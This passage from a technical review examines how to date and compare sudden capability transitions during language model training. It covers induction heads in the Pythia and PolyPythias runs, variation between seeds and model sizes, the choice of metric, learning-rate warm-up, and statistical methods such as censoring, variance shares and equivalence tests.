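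Published studies differ in how they treat unsuccessful runs. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) leaves them out of the average delay but states how many runs succeeded. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* also gives a restricted mean, which counts every unsuccessful run as 50,000 epochs, the length of training. In the example, with a limit of 143,000 steps, the restricted mean is 81,200 steps for the small models and 50,000 for the large ones, which reverses their order. The median doesn't depend on the limit. It is 60,000 steps for the small models, whatever the two unfinished runs would have done later.

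To use all the information, a researcher can fit a distribution of transition steps to the intervals. If F(t) is the probability that a run makes the transition by step t, a run that makes it between steps l and r contributes F(r) − F(l) to the likelihood, and a run that hasn't made it by step c contributes 1 − F(c). The best-fitting distribution maximizes the product of these contributions. With only ten runs per model size, showing the fraction of runs that have made the transition by each checkpoint is also useful, because it requires no assumption about the shape of F or about whether the remaining runs would ever make the transition.

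### Steps, tokens, compute or loss

Even when transitions are dated exactly, their timing may match by one measure of training progress and differ by another. If the Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters both made a transition at step 1,500, each would have read 3.1 billion tokens by then, so the timing would match in steps and tokens but not in compute. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. Without the embeddings, the two models have about 85 and 302 million parameters according to Wang and colleagues, which gives 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations for the smaller model and 5.7 × 10¹⁸ for the larger. The smaller model would therefore have made the transition with less than a third of the compute.

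The number of tokens per step changes with batch size and context length. Aoyama and colleagues found that with larger batches, induction heads formed after fewer steps but more tokens, so whether a large batch seems to speed up or delay the transition depends on which unit a paper reports. The choice of unit should follow from the hypothesis. If the model needs to see a certain amount of text, the transition should occur at the same token count when the batch size changes, whereas if it needs a certain number of weight updates, the transition should occur at the same step count.

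Researchers can also date a transition by the model's loss at the time, which measures how well it predicted text. This helps to compare models that learn at different speeds. Wang and colleagues matched image models trained with different optimizers by training loss for this reason, though they caution that equal loss does not mean an equal optimizer state. Some loss values can also correspond to two points in training. In Pythia-70M, for example, the smoothed loss reached its minimum around step 50,000 and then rose. A transition such as the formation of induction heads also lowers the loss, so the measure used to date the transition partly depends on the transition itself.

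### Whether the metric makes the change look sudden

A sudden improvement on a test may come from how the test is scored. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that when an ability seems to appear abruptly as models grow, much of the apparent jump comes from metrics that give no credit for partial progress. If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score for complete answers rises from 0.03 to 0.33 to 0.77. If p rises steadily over this range, most of the gain in the score therefore comes late.

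The same thing can happen over the course of training. The right token's probability might rise from 0.30 to 0.34 while a rival's falls from 0.33 to 0.31. Under the top-choice criterion, this small change turns a failure into a success and gives an exact date to something that may not have one. Aoyama and colleagues point out that accuracy stays the same while the right token climbs from last place among 50,257 to second. In the run they plotted, accuracy improved slightly later than the attention scores and the right token's average rank.

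To answer Schaeffer and colleagues' objection, Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct token, which gives credit for partial progress. It stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. This only partly answers the objection. Probability is an exponential function of the token's loss, so even if the loss fell steadily from 10 nats to zero, the probability would stay below 0.05 for the first 70 per cent of the time. Their Pythia checkpoints were also mostly a thousand steps apart, so a change that looks instantaneous could be gradual over several hundred steps. Plotting the token's loss at closely spaced checkpoints would be a fairer test of suddenness.

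Their second piece of evidence is harder to explain by the choice of metric. They imposed the attention patterns of a few heads from the checkpoint after the jump on the checkpoint before it, and the earlier checkpoint gained most of the missing performance, so something relevant had changed inside the model between the two. The case is stronger still for induction heads, because the attention scores and Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score, which is a difference between two losses, also change within a short part of training.

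### One prompt or many

The date given by the top-choice criterion also depends on the prompt. Different prompts for the same task gave different dates in the same model, so Baherwani and colleagues dated each ability by a single prompt. They suggest that a model may learn how to copy a string at one time and learn when to apply this skill at others. The choice of prompt can also affect whether a run counts as successful. All ten runs at 410 million parameters eventually solved the prompt used for dating, but only seven appear in the team's comparison of several copying prompts, which excludes runs that failed any of them.

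Transition dates measured with one prompt will usually vary more between runs than dates averaged over many prompts. Suppose the runs' average dates have a true standard deviation of 300 steps, and each prompt's date scatters independently around its run's average with a standard deviation of 900 steps. With one prompt per run, the measured standard deviation between runs is √(300² + 900²), or about 950 steps. Averaging over 25 prompts reduces the scatter from prompts to 180 steps and the measured standard deviation to about 350. A prompt that delays every run's date by the same amount adds nothing to the spread.

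Averaging the test scores instead of the dates can make sudden changes look gradual, because each prompt may flip from failure to success at a different time. Researchers should therefore look at individual prompts to judge how abrupt a transition is, but use many prompts to compare runs.

### The end of warm-up in Pythia

The learning-rate warm-up also confounds any comparison of early transitions in Pythia, because it ends at step 1,430, close to several reported transitions. Trott found previous-token attention emerging around step 1,000, and *PolyPythias* found that the models began giving non-random answers at about the same point. Olsson and colleagues' window for the formation of induction heads corresponds to steps 1,200 to 2,400 in Pythia.

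Close agreement between Pythia runs on the timing of a transition could come from their shared learning-rate warm-up alone, because the learning rate affects how far the weights can move. During a linear warm-up, the learning rates of the first t steps add up to about t² / 2,860 steps at the full rate. The total is about 350 full-rate steps by step 1,000 and about 1,300 by step 2,000, after the warm-up has ended. A transition that needed the equivalent of 800 full-rate steps would happen near step 1,515 in every run with this schedule, whatever its seed or data.

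*PolyPythias* measured how much the directions that encode linguistic information, such as parts of speech, changed between consecutive checkpoints. The change peaked around step 2,000 and then declined roughly in line with the learning rate. But some of the rise before the peak may come from the growing gaps between checkpoints, since a model has more time to change in a thousand steps than in a hundred.

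However, induction heads don't have to form when warm-up ends. The models that Aoyama and colleagues trained finished warm-up after one per cent of training, or 10 million tokens, but their fitted formula gives a transition at about 46 million tokens for a batch of 16 sequences and a context of 1,024 tokens. For Pythia's settings, the same formula puts the start of the score's climb near step 400, well before the learning rate peaks. The warm-up could still affect how fast the score climbs afterwards, and so when it crosses a threshold.

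Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by starting their analysis at step 7,000, but that doesn't work for a transition that ends earlier. Baherwani and colleagues tested their own 5,000-step runs every ten steps, which dates the transition much more precisely, but those runs have the same 1,430-step warm-up. A direct test would double the warm-up to 2,860 steps and change nothing else. The transition should move from about step 1,515 to about step 2,140 if it requires the equivalent of 800 full-rate steps, and stay at about step 1,515 if it depends only on the number of tokens read.

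## Comparing seeds at one model size

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same fifty Pythia runs, ten at each size. *PolyPythias* describes training as largely stable, with the same phases occurring at about the same steps whatever the seed. Baherwani and colleagues report that abilities arise at random points in training. Since both teams studied the same models, their conclusions must differ because of what each team measured.

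### Averages that move together

The evidence for stable timing consists mostly of averages. *PolyPythias* tested each run on eight benchmarks. Models of every size did no better than guessing on four of them. On the other four, accuracy began to rise around step 1,000, and runs of the same size generally stayed close in accuracy.

The models' internal representations followed a similar timetable. The team trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from these representations. On seven such tasks, the probes began to improve around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000. The models started to learn gender agreement earlier, between steps 100 and 1,000, and developed a strong preference for male words at about the same time.

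These dates are rough because the team ran the benchmarks at steps 1,000 and 3,000 and then only every 10,000 steps. Two runs that improved at steps 4,000 and 12,000 would have looked the same, so the agreement on "around step 1,000" holds only to within an order of magnitude.

The hidden Markov model, which used every checkpoint, gives more exact figures. The table shows the mean step at which runs of each size moved from one of the hidden Markov model's five states to the next, with the standard deviation across seeds.

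| Model size | First change | Second change | Third change | Fourth change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31M | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

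At the four smaller sizes, the seeds agree well. The third and fourth changes vary by only 2 to 6 per cent of the step at which they happen. But at 410 million parameters, the standard deviation of the first change is larger than its mean. The team left the two unstable runs at this size out of these figures, so they can't be the reason. The team noted that the remaining runs were also less consistent, but did not explain why. Timing therefore varies a great deal at one model size, even in the study that makes the best case for stability.

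The two unstable runs, seeds 3 and 4, were the only ones among the fifty whose final accuracy on a benchmark was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. Long before the benchmark scores fell in these runs, their weights entered the third of the five states too early and never reached the fourth in the usual way. But this was hard to use as a warning, because the team needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably from its sequence of states.

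### Agreement on individual answers

Two runs can reach the same accuracy at the same step by getting different questions right. *PolyPythias* therefore also compared the runs' answers question by question, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each run chose each option at its observed overall rate, independently of the other run. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If both runs chose each of four options equally often, pₑ would be 0.25. A kappa of 0.7 would then mean that they gave the same answer on 77.5 per cent of questions, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean 62.5 per cent.

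The team compared each new run with the original run of the same size. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training.

The models are only beginning to give non-random answers at the early peak, and the team suspects that they all start out choosing the same wrong ones. For example, if every run chose whichever answer contained the most common words, the runs would agree on many questions without having learned to answer any of them. Kappa doesn't correct for this, because the position of that answer changes from one question to the next. The peak may therefore not mean that all the seeds learn the same thing at the same time. Calculating kappa only on questions that both runs got wrong would be one way to test the team's hypothesis.

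The later kappa of 0.5 is easier to interpret because the team also compared each run's answers with those of its own final checkpoint. That kappa was also about 0.5 between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so around step 10,000 a run agreed with a run from another seed about as much as with its own final checkpoint.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed agreement through training more closely. They used five of the ten seeds at each size and compared the runs' full predictions for 4,662 tokens of text held out from training. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two probability distributions p and q over the next token x is

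D(p, q) = Σ p(x) · log [p(x) / q(x)]

The measure is zero when p and q are identical and grows as q gives less probability to tokens that are likely under p. They preferred it to a correlation because two untrained models both give nearly equal probability to every token, so their predictions are very similar even though the correlation between them is close to zero.

They found four phases. Until about step 16, the runs' predictions stay close to uniform. Between steps 16 and 256, the runs become much more alike as they learn how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they move apart as they start to use the context. After that, they slowly become more alike again. This happens faster in larger models, and runs of the smallest models end training about as different from one another as they began. The loss falls throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the runs all get better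 at predicting text while growing less similar.

This gives some support to the suspicion about shared wrong answers, since the seeds are most alike when their predictions depend on little more than token frequency. The timing doesn't match exactly, because the similarity peaks around step 256 and kappa peaks nearer step 1,000.

The phases are also evidence that different seeds reach the turning points at similar times, although Fehlauer and colleagues did not measure the timing in individual runs. They averaged over pairs of runs, and a turning point would still be visible in that average if a few runs reached it late. Their checkpoints double in step number, so a turning point at step 2,000 could lie anywhere between 1,000 and 4,000. The last turning point comes as in-context learning improves, and they suggest that induction heads may help to stabilize training. Their evidence for this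 is the timing, but the learning-rate warm-up ends in the same period. They mention the warm-up as a possible source of artefacts, but point out that the three smallest models share a learning rate and still differ in how similar their seeds become.

### Sudden changes shared by five runs

An earlier experiment looked at single predictions instead of averages. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2024), Chang, Tu and Bergen reported on five models with 124 million parameters, each trained with different starting weights and a different shuffle of the text. They saved 222 checkpoints per run and recorded the loss on each of a million tokens, keeping each token's context the same every time.

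The loss on a single token often rose or fell suddenly, even though the average over the whole corpus fell smoothly. These sudden changes tended to recur in the other runs. A token's smoothed loss curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in a second run than to the curves of 99.93 per cent of other tokens in that second run.

This figure exaggerates the agreement in timing, because the distance between two curves also depends on their height. An easy token ends with a low loss in every run and a hard one with a high loss, so a token's two curves can be close even if their sudden drops come at different steps. For a stricter comparison, Chang and colleagues dated each token to the point where its loss had fallen halfway from chance level to its minimum. They correlated this date and three other measures between runs, and the correlations ranged from 0.65 to 0.98. Even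 if the correlation for dates was the lowest of these, a token's date in one run would account for about 42 per cent of the variation in its date in another.

They argue from the shared jumps that some learning can't happen until the model reaches a state that makes it possible, much as an induction head can't form before a previous-token head. Every batch is a random sample of the same corpus, and each run read the text in a different order, so no particular piece of text can explain a jump that happens at about the same step in all five runs. If they are right, a transition can be sudden and still happen at a predictable point in training.

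### Dates that scatter

The timing is less regular for a single prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues had the models finish a repeated series of numbers, runs of the same size succeeded at very different training steps, and some of the smaller models never did. The team plots these steps without giving a standard deviation, so the spread is hard to compare with the figures from the hidden Markov model. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a post about the same experiments, reports that the probability of the right number rose from near zero to about 0.6 in one run at 410 million parameters.

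Three other tasks gave similar results. In the first, the model had to finish a word that had occurred earlier in the text, such as "attention" after "atten", and in the second it had to continue a numbered list. In the third, indirect object identification, it had to choose "Mary" rather than "John" to complete a sentence about John giving something to Mary. Even small models learned to finish the repeated word fairly early. Indirect object identification was much rarer, and at around the size of the smallest GPT-2, most seeds often lacked it at the end of training.

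On these tasks, larger models succeeded more often and, on average, earlier. If those averages exclude the unsuccessful runs, they may understate the advantage of size.

The patching experiment shows what changes at the transition. Giving the checkpoint just before the jump the attention patterns from just after it restored most of the missing performance. To choose which heads to patch, the team made one head at a time in the earlier checkpoint use its later pattern and left the rest of the model unchanged, including the information each head copies from the positions it attends to. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer and kept up to 16, excluding heads that were only learning to attend more to the first token. In the copying task, two of these heads had changed from almost uniform attention to the familiar pair of patterns, with one attending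 to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied.

The earlier checkpoint could therefore use the right information once its heads attended to the right place. This is good evidence that what it lacked was the right attention pattern. It is weaker evidence about how few heads were needed, because the team chose the heads for their effect on the same prompt. Both checkpoints also come from one run, so the experiment can't explain why that run learned the pattern tens of thousands of steps before or after another.

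Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each attention head searches for a useful pattern more or less independently, so a model with more heads is likely to find one sooner. They tested this on artificial tasks with a known correct pattern. In one, the model read 16 random bits and had to calculate 16 new ones, each from three of the originals. A one-layer model learned the output bits one at a time, in sudden jumps, and the order and timing varied with the seed. Adding heads lowered the final loss. When the team nudged every head towards the correct pattern, the long waits before each jump disappeared. Adding layers made this task harder, however, so not every way of enlarging a model helps. The team warns that patterns that depend on the content of the text, as in induction heads, may behave differently from the fixed-position patterns in this task.

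### Runs that end in two groups

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* examines many more seeds, but it records how each run ended, not when it changed. In the main experiment, the team trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. In a second experiment, they used 250 seeds per size and trained the models to write out the numbers between two given endpoints. The training sequences had up to 30 numbers, and the test sequences had 60.

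To see how the split between good and poor runs depends on size, the team counted an addition run as successful if it scored above 20 per cent. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped from low to high once successes outnumbered failures. Someone who trained one model per size would probably see that jump and conclude that the ability requires a model at least that large. The real minimum was much lower, since some runs could already add longer numbers with three layers, or with two heads per layer when the team varied the width instead.

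Larger models don't always succeed more often. On the counting task, the share of four-layer models that succeeded first fell and then rose as width increased. Accuracy among the successful runs improved throughout.

The runs still formed two clusters when the team replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any token of the answer, so strict scoring did not create the two groups. But in the experiment where the team compared the two measures, the runs' losses on ordinary training text formed a single smooth peak.

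That experiment used a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Training large models from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so the team replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights and continued training on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most of the 80 runs scored close to zero because they failed to answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25 per cent, the score from guessing. Above 20 per cent, every run scored around 25 per cent or better. The larger version, with 1.5 billion parameters, did so consistently at 10 per cent. For the smaller model at 10 per cent, a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution of the loss across runs (p < 0.001).

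Another experiment trained 80 models per setting to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a wrong rule, which moves the first auxiliary. With three layers, most runs scored around 70 per cent on sentences where the two rules give different questions, so they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100 per cent and some scored zero. The larger models were more consistent, but the seed still affected which rule they followed.

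A single process could produce both the two groups of final scores and the scattered dates. Suppose a run that hasn't yet acquired an ability has the same small chance of acquiring it at every step. If the average wait is 100,000 steps, about 76 per cent of runs will succeed within Pythia's 143,000 steps. If it is 50,000 steps, 94 per cent will, and if it is 25,000 steps, nearly all will. Larger models would then succeed both earlier and more often because their average wait is shorter, and failed runs would eventually succeed if training continued.

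Under this model, the standard deviation of the waiting times should equal their mean. The first change of state at 410 million parameters, at 18,000 ± 22,600 steps, comes fairly close. At the smaller sizes, the timing of the changes varies far too little to fit. The model also fits the question task badly, because a run that scores zero has consistently learned the wrong rule and may never leave it. In that case, the seed determines which of two outcomes occurs, and training longer may not help.

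### How far the findings conflict

Average accuracy varies less between seeds than the dates of individual transitions, partly because averaging over many questions cancels out much of the random variation. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and each run has an independent 50% chance of having learned each one by step 10,000. The runs' accuracies will have a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points, although any two runs will differ on about half the questions. Their accuracy curves could look almost identical even if the step at which each run learned a given question were nearly random.

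Real runs are more alike than this, or kappa would be lower. But with a kappa of 0.5, many individual answers can still differ, which fits the different dates that Baherwani and colleagues found for different copying prompts. At 410 million parameters, these prompts relied on some of the same heads. On average, about 23 per cent of the most important heads for two or more prompts were common to all of them, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance, though in one seed the overlap was barely above chance. This fits the idea of a single copying mechanism that the model learns to apply to different prompts at different times. The team does not report whether the seeds' dates move closer together when averaged over many prompts, which is the comparison needed to test this explanation.

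Chang and colleagues also studied single tokens, but found that the tokens' learning curves were similar in all five runs, so using a single prompt is not enough to make the timing random. The type of prediction probably matters too, and the choice between a smoothed loss and a strict test of the top answer may also matter.

Timing may vary less between seeds for common patterns learned early than for rare ones learned late. Ordinary text contains many tokens that a model can predict from frequent short phrases, but few documents require it to copy a long string of numbers. Chang and colleagues found that models learned common tokens earlier and with less variation between runs, and learned tokens in longer contexts later and with more variation. Fehlauer and colleagues found that seeds agreed well on common tokens but ended training further apart on rare ones than they had been at the start.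 Seeds also agreed more on grammatical words such as "the" than on nouns. That may be because grammatical words are common, since they tended to vary more between runs in Chang and colleagues' regressions, which adjust for frequency.

Researchers have tested the correlation between rarity and disagreement across seeds. It is only plausible that rarity also makes the timing of a transition vary more between seeds. Tang and colleagues' late, run-dependent rise in trait transfer fits this idea, as does the early appearance of word completion in the Pythia models. The hidden Markov model is evidence against lateness alone causing the variation, since its last change of state comes near step 100,000 and varies little at most model sizes. But that model uses statistics of the weights, which may follow the learning-rate schedule more closely than any ability does. A good test would date common and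 rare patterns in the same fifty runs using one criterion, then compare the spread between seeds at each level of frequency.

*PolyPythias* and the paper by Baherwani and colleagues used the same runs, so the kind of seed cannot explain why they disagree. But it does affect how to interpret the differences in timing between runs. Both Baherwani and colleagues and *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* attribute these differences to the random starting weights. Yet every new Pythia seed also changed the batch composition, so a run may have learned to copy early because of the text in its batches. The five models of Chang and colleagues also differed in both ways. This matters less when runs agree, since similar timing despite both changes is evidence that neither has much effect.

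The unstable runs allow a small check of whether late copying is caused by unstable training. Among the models with 410 million parameters, only seeds 2, 3 and 8 failed any of the copying prompts. Of these, only seed 3 had trained unstably, and seed 4, the other unstable run, passed every prompt. Instability is therefore a poor guide to which runs learn to copy. The replacement models wc1 and wc2 could separate the effect of starting weights from that of text, because they differ from Rerun1234 only in their starting weights. If their copying dates differed by much more than the noise floor, the starting weights would be responsible, at least at 160 million parameters.

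## Comparing model sizes trained on the same data

Changing a model's size also changes its starting weights, so any gap between the transition steps of two sizes includes some effect of the initialization seed. The spread between seeds at one size shows how big a gap has to be before size is the more likely cause. This check is impossible in many comparisons across sizes because they are based on the original Pythia suite, which has only one run per size.

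### Four tasks across the Pythia suite

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison of circuits over training at several model sizes, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They tested seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on four simple tasks. One was indirect object identification, the same choice between "Mary" and "John" that Baherwani and colleagues tested. In another, the model had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence. The greater-than task asked it to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with two digits above 32. The last was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The keys on the cabinet".

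The scores reflected partial progress. For the name and pronoun tasks, the score was the right word's logit (the raw value that the model converts into a probability) minus the wrong word's logit. For the other two tasks, it was the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones.

All the models except the smallest ended training with similar scores, and each ability tended to develop at a similar token count regardless of model size. Above a certain size, extra parameters did not speed up learning. On indirect object identification, the models between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the learning curves of the two largest models looked more like that of Pythia-160M. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models succeeded earlier on average, but they counted a success only when the right name was the model's top prediction on a single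 prompt, and a model can rank "Mary" above "John" long before "Mary" becomes its top prediction.

Tigges and colleagues then looked for the circuits behind these abilities in the five models up to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they estimated how much the score would change if the signal along one connection between components came from a corrupted prompt, such as one with the names swapped. They kept the smallest set of connections they could find that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. They also measured how strongly the attention heads in each circuit behaved like each of four known types.

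| Head type | What it does | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token | Soon after 2 billion tokens in most models |
| Successor | Raises the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" | At about the same time as induction heads |
| Name-mover | Attends to the right name and copies it | Between 2 and 8 billion tokens |
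| Copy-suppression | Lowers the probability of a word that is already in the text and that the model is about to repeat | In the same period as name-movers, but at varying speeds |

Each type of head appeared with, or just before, the ability it supports, which suggests that the growth of these heads limits how fast a model learns the task. The finding also fits the result for induction heads, whose timing Aoyama and colleagues predicted without using model size.

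But the timing matches only roughly across sizes. The range from 2 to 8 billion tokens covers about steps 1,000 to 4,000 and contains only three public checkpoints. The measure also makes the date less precise, because it adds up the scores of all the heads in the circuit at each checkpoint. It can therefore rise either because a head changes its behaviour or because an existing head joins the circuit.

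To explain the similar timing, the team points to a theory that models learn skills in order of how often each skill helps predict text. Models trained on the same corpus would then learn each skill at about the same time, so the statistics of the corpus would set the timing of the transitions. But the shared data order or training recipe could explain the agreement just as well.

With only one run per size, the seed could also have created or hidden a difference between sizes. The two largest models learned indirect object identification slowly, which might be an effect of size, but the evidence is only one run of each. *PolyPythias* stops at 410 million parameters, so it can't show how much runs of models that large normally vary.

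### The same algorithm in different heads

The heads that carry out a task can change long after the model has learned it. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, in layer 5, lost its role near the end of training as a head in layer 11 took on more of it. The model's scores on the tasks stayed stable throughout.

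Someone who tracked only the head in layer 11 would date the successor transition to near the end of training, although the model could do the task almost from the start. It is safer to follow the strongest head at each checkpoint, or the total over all heads.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the fully trained Pythia-160M identifies the indirect object. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before. A second group, the S-inhibition heads, uses this information to make the name-mover heads attend less to "John", so they copy "Mary". Copy-suppression heads separately lower the probability of "John", the name that occurs more often.

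The team then measured how much the model relied on each step at earlier checkpoints and at other sizes:

reliance = (effect of disabling the heads in question) / (effect of disabling every component that could play the same part)

Once the circuit had formed, this share stayed fairly constant in all four models tested, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the name-movers and copy-suppression heads. Unlike the 160-million-parameter circuit, the larger models' circuits also used duplicate-token heads, which detect a repeated word directly.

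This is good evidence that an algorithm can stay the same when the attention heads that carry it out change. It is weaker evidence about the transition itself, because the measurements start only once every type of head is in place. A share of 50 per cent is also consistent with the model reaching the same answer by a second method.

The circuits were more stable in larger models, where fewer components joined or left between checkpoints. The circuits also had more components in larger models, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. These correlations are rough because they come from only five models.

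### From word frequency to longer phrases

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) studies a more general change, the shift from predicting common words to predicting words that fit their context. It compares the models' predictions with n-gram probabilities. An n-gram is a sequence of n words. A word's 5-gram probability reflects how often it follows the previous four words in the training corpus, and its unigram probability is its frequency in that corpus.

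At each checkpoint, they fitted a linear regression to the probabilities that the model gave to about 78,000 words in natural sentences:

log p(word) = a + b₁ · log p₁(word) + b₅ · log p₅(word) + c · similarity + error

Here p₁ and p₅ are the unigram and 5-gram probabilities, and similarity measures how close the word's meaning is to that of the words before it. The team put all the variables on a common scale, so the weights b₁, b₅ and c are comparable.

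The weights passed through three phases in every model. First b₁ rose sharply, so the model was mostly predicting common words. Then b₁ fell while b₅ rose. In the third phase, both changed more slowly. At the peak of b₁, the regression explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variation in the model's predictions.

Models of every size went through the same phases, but at different points in training. In Pythia, larger models generally reached them earlier. In a family of GPT-2 models with 117 and 345 million parameters and four seeds per size, the larger models reached them later. The effect changes direction between families, so it is hard to attribute to size alone. Something that varies with size, such as the learning rate, may be responsible.

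The comparison between families is also evidence against the idea that each phase requires a fixed number of tokens. The GPT-2 models trained on about half a million tokens per step, a quarter of Pythia's figure, so they should have taken four times as many steps if this were true. They generally took fewer steps than Pythia. Since the two families differ in corpus and training recipe, the result can't show which difference mattered. Pythia's long warm-up is one candidate, because its models start to learn word frequencies while the learning rate is still low.

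Michaelov and colleagues also trained 18 models, named Parc, with six seeds each of a Pythia transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model. All have between 130 and 169 million parameters. Mamba and RWKV process text by updating a running memory instead of attending to earlier tokens. The three architectures received the same OpenWebText sequences at the same steps, so a difference in timing between them could not come from the text. All 18 models went through the phases, and the correlation between their predictions was at least 0.93 from step 80 onward.

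The phases therefore don't depend on attention. But any two models that have learned how common each word is will agree on most of what this measure captures, which makes such a high correlation less surprising. The Parc runs also stop after 4,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, so they can't show whether later transitions agree as well.

### How much of the variation comes from size

Ten runs per size make it possible to separate the effect of size from that of the seed. *PolyPythias* reports when the second change of state in its hidden Markov model occurs, which allows a simple calculation for the four sizes from 14 to 160 million parameters.

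In thousands of steps, the average of the four mean dates is

(38 + 42 + 28 + 18) / 4 = 31.5

The means differ from this average by 6.5, 10.5, −3.5 and −13.5. The variance between sizes is the sum of the squared differences divided by one less than the number of sizes:

(42.25 + 110.25 + 12.25 + 182.25) / 3 = 115.7

The variance between seeds is the average of the squared spreads across the seeds of each size:

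(3.5² + 2.6² + 3.1² + 0.8²) / 4 = 7.3

Size therefore accounts for

115.7 / (115.7 + 7.3) = 0.94

or about 94 per cent of the variance. Dividing by four instead of three in the second step would give 92 per cent. Each mean also contains a little seed noise, but subtracting it (7.3 / 10 = 0.7) leaves the answer at 94 per cent.

The calculation treats the published spreads as standard deviations. The table in *PolyPythias* doesn't define them, but the paper measures stability with standard deviations elsewhere. If they were standard errors of the mean, the variance between seeds would be ten times as large and the share due to size would fall to about 60 per cent.

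The same calculation gives 93 per cent for the first change of state, 89 for the third and 88 for the fourth. At these four sizes, a model's size predicts the timing much better than its seed does. *PolyPythias* describes the changes as happening at similar steps across sizes. Both descriptions can be right, because a range from 18,000 to 42,000 steps is narrow on a plot that covers the whole of training but wide compared with a spread of 3,000 steps between seeds.

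Comparing a single run of each size can also give the wrong order. On average, the model with 31 million parameters changes 4,000 steps later than the one with 14 million, but the gap between one run of each size would have a standard deviation of √(3,500² + 2,600²), or about 4,400 steps. Nearly one such pair in five would therefore show the larger model changing first.

Part of the effect could come from the learning rate, which varies with model size in Pythia. But among the three smallest models, which share a learning rate, size still accounts for about 84 per cent of the variance in the second change.

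A more serious problem is that the team fitted the hidden Markov model separately at each size. The second change in the 14-million-parameter runs may not be the same event as the second change in the 160-million-parameter runs, in which case the calculation compares the timing of different events. The team did apply the hidden Markov models from the four smaller sizes to the 410-million-parameter runs, and for three of those sizes the resulting states predicted the large runs' final scores almost perfectly. But there were only ten scores, and two came from the unstable runs, so accurate prediction mainly required separating failed runs from normal ones. Fitting one hidden Markov model to all the sizes together would be a better check.

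The 410-million-parameter runs, whose transition dates vary far more, weaken the conclusion further. Including them, but not the two unstable runs, lowers the share attributed to size to about 42 per cent. The apparent trend towards earlier transitions in larger models also no longer holds, because the 410-million-parameter runs changed later on average than the 160-million-parameter runs.

### Testing for equal timing

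When a comparison finds no significant difference between two sizes, it is tempting to conclude that their timing is the same. The second change of state shows why this is a mistake. Its mean date is 18,000 steps at 160 million parameters and 35,000 at 410 million, almost twice as late. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is

17,000 ± 2.36 × √(800² / 10 + 24,100² / 8)

which runs from about −3,000 to 37,000 steps. (The 2.36 comes from the t distribution, which allows for the small number of runs.) The interval includes zero, so a standard test finds no significant difference. Yet the data are also compatible with a delay of 37,000 steps. The test failed to find a difference because the large runs vary so much, and with fewer runs or noisier dates almost any two sizes would pass it.

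A strong correlation between two curves doesn't show equal timing either. *PolyPythias* reports average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between sizes for its measurements of linguistic information during training. Two curves that both rise and then level off will correlate strongly even if one rises somewhat later. The paper also pools seven linguistic tasks, so a task that is easy at every size raises the correlation regardless of timing.

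To show that two sizes make a transition at the same time, a researcher has to choose a margin, Δ, which is the smallest difference in timing that would matter. The researcher then uses an equivalence test to try to reject both the claim that the larger model makes the transition at least Δ later and the claim that it does so at least Δ earlier. Rejecting both at the 5 per cent level is the same as finding that the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

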